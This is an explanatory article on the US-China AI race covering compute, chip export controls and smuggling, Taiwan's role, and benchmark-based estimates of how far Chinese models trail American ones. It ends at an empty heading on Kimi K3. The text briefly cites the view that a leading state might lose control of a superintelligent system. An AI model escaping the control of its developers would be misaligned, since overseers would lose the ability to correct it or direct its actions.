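# The AI race between states: compute, distributed data centres and the cost of being a year behind

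## What the AI race is and which questions decide how much it matters

The AI race is the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and turn it into economic and military power. Private companies do nearly all of the building, while the two governments fund research, approve power plants and data centres, buy AI for their armed forces and decide who may sell advanced chips to whom. Four beliefs recur in the debate: that computing power decides who leads, that the location of data centres affects how much pressure one state can put on another, that a country can tolerate being about a year behind the best models, and that competition makes AI development more dangerous. How far each belief is true depends largely on facts about AI that are still uncertain.

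### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Today's are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT. Increasingly, they also work as agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. Companies keep some of their strongest models in-house, so outsiders see only the most capable models that have been made public.

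Such a model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer repeatedly feeds the model text, code and images, checks how well the model predicted what came next and adjusts the weights slightly, across trillions of words. Further rounds of training reward useful answers and correct solutions. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes little computation per question, but a great many people ask questions, and an agent that works for hours uses far more computation than a chatbot that replies once. Both stages need computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, told a House committee in April that American data centres were reaching a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor,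 and running hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

Developers buy on this scale because of scaling laws. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that a model's performance rises at a predictable rate as the model, its training data and the compute behind it grow. Many leaders of the big labs expect this pattern to continue, and they are raising money on that expectation.

In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models. China's main developers are the internet companies Alibaba and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, while Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. Chan put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that American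 private investment in AI was 23 times China's, a ratio that excludes Chinese state funds. Even so, Chan judged that the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by "several months or more", not by years.

Chinese developers also release many of their best models as open-weight, meaning that anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run the model. Most top American models are closed, and customers pay to use them over the internet.

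Winter-Levy and Leicht estimate in *Foreign Affairs* (2026) that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the world's computing power and 70 percent of its top researchers. Other countries matter to the race mostly as customers, suppliers and hosts. The US government owns none of the leading American labs and cannot set production targets for them. Its most direct means of influencing China is export controls, which limit the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to certain countries. The Chinese government steers its AI industry more openly, through national plans and state investment funds.

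### How the competition came to be called a race

American officials spoke of winning in AI before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) delivered its *Final Report*, a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". The call to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) became prominent in November 2024, with the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created this commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

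The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains", and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition combines human-level AI with superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability, though most writers treat the two separately. The commission recommended that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Pentagon give their supplies a "DX" rating, which moves orders to the front of the queue. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). At the time, Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military.

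President Trump put the idea more bluntly in September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive had urged the day before. He was unwilling to give up the American lead, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The menu on the White House website lists "Lead the World in SI", short for superintelligence, first among the administration's priorities. It appears on the page for *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026), a December release about a chip factory in Arizona. Company leaders, who have products to protect, use similar language. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of steps that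 "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Chan told the House committee that Beijing aims to use AI as a general tool across the economy rather than to build AGI. He pointed to the 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, both meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services. In his account, China is running several races of its own, in cheap and efficient models, adoption and robotics.

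### Objections to the word

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests between the two countries. The countries compete to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure. The fifth contest is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both should want to avoid. A country could win one of these contests and lose the others. People who talk of winning also disagree about what it means. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, who would call it a win if 80 percent of the world used American technology. Having the best model is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching that market share.

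Another objection to the term "arms race" is that AI is more like electricity than a missile. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) treats it as a general-purpose technology rather than a single new weapon. A state can therefore benefit from a rival's progress. A Chinese missile makes the United States less safe, but a Chinese model that finds a new antibiotic may leave Americans better off. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes the more practical criticism that American debates focus on chips, frontier models and cloud computing, where the United States is strong, and overlook the areas where China can compete well.

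Rendall and colleagues object to racing. They argue that at most one side can come first, and it might not be the United States; that a race could make war more likely; and that nobody wins if the leader loses control of a superintelligent system. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so loud American talk of a race could help to start one.

These objections count against describing the rivalry as a race between two competitors with a finish line, but they don't show that there is no rivalry. Each government watches what the other builds and treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security. How much it matters to be ahead, and by how long, is still an open question.

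### Three assumptions

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*, offers the most useful way into that question. Sullivan and Feldman argue that confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions about how far AI will go, how easily others can copy it, and what China is trying to do. Jake Sullivan was national security adviser to President Biden, whose administration introduced the broad chip controls of 2022 and 2023. The essay openly aims to preserve American advantage, but its questions are just as useful to any other country.

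On how far AI will go, they contrast superintelligence with what they call "bounded and jagged" intelligence. Superintelligence would far outpace humans and could improve itself, with AI systems doing the research that produces better systems, which would then do the next round faster. Bounded and jagged AI would still be impressive, but progress would hit limits for a while, and a system brilliant at mathematics might still be poor at judgement or physical work. According to Segal, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if the scaling laws hold. Rendall and colleagues cite a slower forecast, a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but they note that estimates have shortened quickly since. They also think the first stage of self-improvement may have begun, since AI agents already do much of the engineering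 at AI companies. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. That delay would apply to some degree even if superintelligence arrived early.

The dispute over copying is about what a follower has to copy. A finished model can leak or be stolen. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Sullivan and Feldman contrast these shortcuts with the chips, data, experienced staff and infrastructure needed to train and serve a frontier model at scale. Someone who steals a model's weights gets none of these, and needs a great deal of compute to serve the model to millions of users.

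American politicians tend to stress China's shortcuts. In a joint report in November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chan accepts that distillation is a serious problem but denies that it explains all of China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese labs publish their own innovations. American companies can widen the gap by guarding access to their models if China stays close mainly by distillation, but this would do little if China stays close through its own research.

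China's intentions are the hardest of the three to determine. A November 2026 investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party conflicts with Chan's account. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the committee's conclusion that Beijing wants "the full AI stack, not just competitive applications", meaning everything from chipmaking machines to finished products. The same month, a bulletin from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier models, which would be odd if its government had no interest in the frontier. This evidence is not conclusive. A country can want its own chips for independence without wanting to reach superintelligence first. Chan himself attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption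 partly to its shortage of compute and capital, so it is hard to tell from outside whether China has chosen not to race or lacks the resources to.

Two answers to each of three questions make eight possible worlds, which Sullivan and Feldman number and describe in turn.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Character of the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Between an arms race and a space race |
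| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread of very dangerous capabilities |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long, grinding contest in innovation |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A contest to commercialise and spread AI faster |
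| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over adoption, as with 5G mobile networks |

The two authors acknowledge that the either-or answers are a simplification. China may be partly racing, and catching up may be hard in some respects and easy in others.

### The same year in two worlds

A country that is one year behind has today what the leader had a year ago. In World Eight this is a nuisance. Progress is moderate, so a year-old model does most of what the newest one does. Copying is easy, so the country may need much less than a year to reach the leader's present level. Diffusion, the spread of AI into firms, public services and armed forces, matters most, so a country that has put last year's models into its factories and hospitals may well gain more than one that uses better models in only a few offices.

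Being a year behind could matter much more in World One. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, without an agreement to slow down, AI could bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". A country one year behind would then, on average, trail its rival by the equivalent of ten years' progress at the old pace in weapons, medicine and code-breaking. The gap could grow even if the lag stayed at one year, because each year would bring more progress than the one before. A follower short of chips might also need far longer than a year to reach the leader's present level. In the extreme case that Sullivan and Feldman mention but do not assume, the leader's advantage helps it advance even faster, and the follower never catches up. All of this assumes that the leader can control the AI it has built, which Rendall and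 colleagues doubt.

Nobody can say with confidence which of these worlds is the real one, but a government does not have to believe in World One to act on it, because a modest chance of falling ten years behind may matter more than a high chance of a minor setback. Sullivan and Feldman therefore advise Washington to plan for the world it thinks most likely while insuring against the worst. They also expect that one world could turn into another, with China starting to race almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence while China held back. Governments can also make catching up harder or easier, chiefly through what they allow others to buy.

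## Who can make AI chips and what export controls achieve

Making an AI chip involves companies in several countries, and at some steps only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Export controls rely on this. A government can keep a rival short of computing power by restricting a single step that the rival cannot do alone, provided that the few countries whose companies can do it cooperate.

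### From design to finished chip

China has plenty of AI chip designers, including Huawei, which designs the Ascend line, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Their main American competitor is Nvidia, which dominates the world market. Google and Amazon also design chips, largely for their own data centres. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

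A factory then uses light to print the design onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, in a step known as lithography. The finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, made by ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. DUV light has a longer wavelength and cannot print such fine lines in one exposure, so the factory builds up each layer from several slightly offset exposures. This works, but it is slow, and every extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

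Chips calculate with tiny switches called transistors, and lithography limits how many of them a factory can fit on a chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, will fit about 224 million on each square millimetre of Nvidia's new Rubin chip. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits 113 million with its best process in mass production. Only Samsung and Intel come close to TSMC, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage over SMIC through 2030.

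SMIC could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, known as dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of small phone chips usable would leave 12 percent of the largest AI dies usable. This probably explains why Huawei built its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, from two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, whereas its predecessor used two of about 665.

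Memory is currently a tighter limit than fabrication. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply Nvidia. In China, CXMT and the much smaller XMC are only starting to produce HBM in volume, and their products are two generations old. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would yield tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. Huawei has far too little HBM for that many dies, so it designed one version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory that CXMT can already make in quantity.

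The last step, advanced packaging, joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC leads here too, but China is in a better position than in lithography or memory, because companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Most of the machines for bonding dies together also fall outside the export controls. Huawei hopes to use this strength to stack two layers of processor, which would add transistors without finer lithography. Its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, while Nvidia plans a similar design with denser layers for 2028.

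### How much each side produces

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, gives the most widely used comparison, forecasting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and is campaigning for tighter controls, so it matters where these numbers come from. They match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations in which McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make.

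McGuire calculated two cases, and the 4 and 2 percent that Anthropic cited come from the one more generous to Huawei. For that case he assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected. For his median case he assumed half as many chips, which gives Huawei a share of under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

Epoch AI later produced a more detailed estimate based on Huawei's memory supply. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips. Because the chips differ in power, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's output is then 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the edges of Epoch AI's range of uncertainty, that figure reaches at most 6 percent.

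| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | under 3% | 1% | – |
| McGuire, high case | 4% | 2% | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | about 0.5% | – | about 1% |
| Epoch AI, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | – | – | about 11% |

Huawei is still far from independence. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips for 2026 will contain Chinese HBM. Half will use the slower memory, and most of the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

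These figures compare Huawei with Nvidia, not China with the United States. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's output of AI computing power. That would put China's total at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's. Counting Google's and Amazon's chips would widen the gap. But Nvidia sells worldwide, so its output is not the same as the computing power inside the United States.

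Anthropic's other headline figure is that America would have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. Anthropic attributes this to "one study" and does not explain the study's method. The ratio is smaller than the 25-fold gap in output between Nvidia and Huawei, which is plausible because Chinese companies also use foreign chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented. But the figure is a forecast that depends on a policy change and deserves less weight than the production estimates, whose assumptions anyone can check.

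All the production figures measure theoretical computing power. Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice, because its software leaves more of each chip idle. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. But some of the work of answering users depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing power. If Huawei's best Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. China's shortage is therefore less severe for running models than for training them.

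### Controls on chips and controls on tools

A ban on selling chips takes effect at once but leaves the buyer free to make its own. Banning the sale of chipmaking tools gradually limits what the buyer can make, though it changes little at first because factories keep running the machines they have.

The United States restricts China's access to both AI chips and the tools for making them. In October 2022 it banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. American rules also bar Chinese companies from using foreign factories such as TSMC's to make advanced AI chips, and since December 2024 the rules have covered HBM. The first Trump administration began restricting the tools, and the Biden administration expanded those restrictions.

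Export controls on chipmaking machines need more help from allies than controls on chips do. The leading AI chips are American designs, so American law applies directly to most of them, but many of the best chipmaking machines are Dutch or Japanese. The controls have gaps where governments have not agreed. For one step of chip stacking, for example, they cover a machine from the American company Lam Research but not a competing one from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Anthropic wants governments to close similar gaps for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, and to restrict the repairs and maintenance that machines already in Chinese factories need.

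Mistakes in controlling exports of chipmaking tools are also harder to undo than mistakes with chips, because a lithography machine can print chips for a decade or more, while an AI chip falls behind newer models within a few years.

### How banned chips reach China

Smugglers mostly deal in complete servers rather than loose chips. A company outside China can buy servers legally, then ship them to China or sell them to someone who will. To the manufacturer, this looks like an ordinary sale to a permitted country. The largest known case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to Anthropic.

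For comparison, Nvidia's licensed sales of data-centre products to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. If the Supermicro servers held chips like the B300, at about $40,000 each, that sum would buy roughly 50,000 of them after allowing for the rest of the hardware. This is less than 1 percent of Nvidia's yearly production, but on paper 50,000 B300s can do as much arithmetic as more than 300,000 Ascend 950s. A leak of this size can therefore matter a great deal to China, which is short of compute.

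In December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators also asked him about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. A few days later prosecutors charged the head of a Chinese electronics company, which worked with Megaspeed, with conspiring to divert servers (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

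Huawei has also obtained foreign parts for its own chips. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the rules. Epoch AI says that Huawei ordered them through another company, Sophgo, and paid about $500 million. Chinese companies also legally bought some 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, just before the ban on it took effect, which shows how much a government can lose by letting buyers see a ban coming. The dies and the HBM supplied much of what went into Huawei's chips in 2025, so 2026 is the first year Huawei has had to rely largely on Chinese factories.

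Smuggling on this scale cannot close the gap. In Epoch AI's extreme scenario, Huawei spends more than $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it can get at home. It still produces only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers can also rent banned chips in data centres abroad, though a US rule of November 2026 restricts this.

### What Nvidia may sell to China now

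American policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, then let them resume about three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Since January 2026 the government has reviewed H200 export applications case by case, and it charges a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States on their way to China.

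McGuire warned that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until at least 2028. But in July the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle had shifted from Washington to Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China issued its own import licences case by case and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

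By November around 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

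Congress now wants firmer limits. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. On 9 December this bill and two others, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on course to pass within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). The package covers chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Beijing has called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

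### Whether the controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls, notably Huang, argue that the controls push China to build its own industry faster than it otherwise would. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but there is evidence for it. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Without the controls, many of these customers would probably have bought Nvidia's chips.

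Their suppliers are growing too. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Besi, a leading maker of die-bonding machines, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's software could improve, because Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to find and report its faults.

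Supporters of the controls reply that this growth starts from very little and that Nvidia is growing too. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. Even under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Much of Huawei's lag results directly from the controls. SMIC cannot match TSMC's density because it has no EUV machines, and Huawei is short of HBM partly because it can no longer buy it legally.

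Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the restrictions. This timing weakens the claim that the controls caused the drive for self-sufficiency, but they may still have speeded it up. A ban on the better chip leaves Alibaba little choice but to use a worse one, which state money alone cannot make it do.

After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing left 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong, equal on paper to about two-thirds of Huawei's whole output for 2026. If American restrictions were the main reason for China's push to make its own chips, Beijing should have welcomed the H200s. McGuire had read China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to win access to better chips, but that explanation fits less well now that China has turned away most of the better chips too. Beijing seems willing to accept a serious shortage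 today to protect its own chipmakers, and American sales would probably not change its mind. It may have reached this position because the controls showed how quickly supplies could stop, but lifting them now would not make Beijing forget that.

The controls have probably both restricted China's chip supply and strengthened its chip industry. The restriction is the larger effect and should last until about 2030, but the balance after that is much less certain. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei. If Huawei's stacked chips work, the lack of EUV machines will also hurt it less. A government has a good case for the controls if it expects the decisive years of AI to come before 2030, but if it expects a contest lasting decades, it has more reason to worry about a Chinese industry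 that no longer needs anything from abroad.

### Why Taiwan is a weak point for both sides

The American lead in chips depends on factories the United States does not control. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia's plans up to 2028 rely on TSMC's next manufacturing processes and packaging. TSMC also has factories in Arizona, but it introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. China claims Taiwan as its territory. A war, a blockade or a major earthquake could stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips, and no other company could replace it quickly.

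China would suffer as well. TSMC fabricates every Nvidia chip that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, and Chinese electronics makers use many other Taiwanese chips. China could not expect to run TSMC's factories if it captured them, because they need machines, spare parts and engineers from ASML and other foreign suppliers, whose governments would presumably stop the supply.

The losses would be unequal. On Epoch AI's figures for 2028, a year without TSMC would deprive Nvidia's customers of nearly 100 million H100-equivalents, while Huawei, using SMIC's dies and Chinese memory, could still make about one million. The United States would keep its far larger stock of installed chips, but of the two countries, only China would still be adding AI chips in significant numbers. Successful export controls increase this imbalance, because the less China gets from TSMC, the less it would lose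 if TSMC's factories stopped.

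## How far Chinese models trail American ones

China's best models are only months behind the American ones, despite the country's shortage of computing power. Estimates published in 2026 put the lag at a few weeks to nine months, and sometimes differ for the same model. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests and the method of converting test scores into time.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

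Developers and outside testers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing bugs in real software. A benchmark score is the percentage of tasks a model solves. To convert scores into a lag in time, a tester has to place all the models on one scale of ability, then find when the leader's models first reached the follower's current level.

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does this with item response theory, a method from the design of school and psychological tests. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

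P = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a more able model succeeds more often. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This puts models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

CAISI (2026) applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in a report published in May. The tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and each field counted equally. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of error of 28 points.

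On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time.

The same difference in ability looks much smaller on easy tasks. Where V4 Pro succeeds 90 percent of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about 99 percent. The two countries therefore look level on CAISI's three sets of school-level competition maths problems, which have become easy for both models. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on each set, and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. The gap is much wider on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on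 it and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

To convert points into months, CAISI plots each country's record-setting models by release date and fits a straight line through them. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines. For V4 Pro, it was about eight months. This matches a direct comparison, since V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the rules on chip exports. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". His department has an interest in finding that American models lead. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw how V4 Pro did on them, and anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the public tests.

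### Why developers report smaller gaps

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. The model was therefore two or eight months behind, depending on whose tests are used.

A developer can publish only the benchmarks on which its model does well. It can also train a model for well-known tests, and public questions often end up in training data by accident. CAISI therefore includes non-public tasks, such as PortBench. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. American developers also choose which results to publish, so the fairest comparison uses the same outside tests for both countries' models.

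Even with good tests, a single figure for the lag hides differences between fields. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 93 percent on problems from a Stanford maths tournament, against 92 for GPT-5. On repairing real software, it scored 56 percent against GPT-5's 63. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from six months earlier in overall ability, but one from four months earlier in cybersecurity. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

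### Epoch AI's longer record

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. A benchmark with a steep slope is good at separating models of similar ability.

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. In its data, which run to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's figure of eight months is close to this average, although the two organisations use different sets of benchmarks.

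Epoch AI gives a shorter lag of four months for 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The difference probably matters little, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6.

The average distance between open and closed models in 2026 was eight ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the release in September 2024 of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, eight points would take seven months, not four. But the frontier rose faster last winter, from about 150 points in mid-November to about 159 in late April, and at that pace eight points take less than five months.

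China's lag, measured in months, can shrink even if the gap in ability stays the same. At the end of 2025, the best American model was about eight or nine points ahead of the best Chinese one. That gap had hardly changed by the following spring, although the lag in months was much shorter. A government that wants to know what its rival can do that it cannot should look at the gap in points as well as the lag in months.

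### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

Stanford's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, as reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

The percentage appears to be a ratio of ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena's ratings work like those of chess players. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes is

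1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Only the difference between two Arena ratings is meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. The top models have ratings of around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which the rating formula converts to a win rate of 56 percent. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the win rate would stay the same but the lead would fall to 1.6 percent.

A win rate of 56 percent means that people who compare the best American and Chinese models on their own questions prefer the American answer only slightly more often. But many of those questions are easy for both models, and voters may reward style as well as substance. The win rate does not measure how many months China is behind, or how the models compare on work that few people could judge.

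Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also measures the gap as a percentage. It fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and was about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The fall suggests that Chinese models were improving quickly, but such percentages also tend to shrink as models approach the maximum score. A model that scores 98 percent is only about 3 percent ahead of one that scores 95, although the weaker model makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

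China Daily, a state newspaper, also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at "two to three months". In the same article Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, calls Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. His account fits CAISI's results, in which the models are close on the easier tests and far apart on several of the harder ones.

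### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

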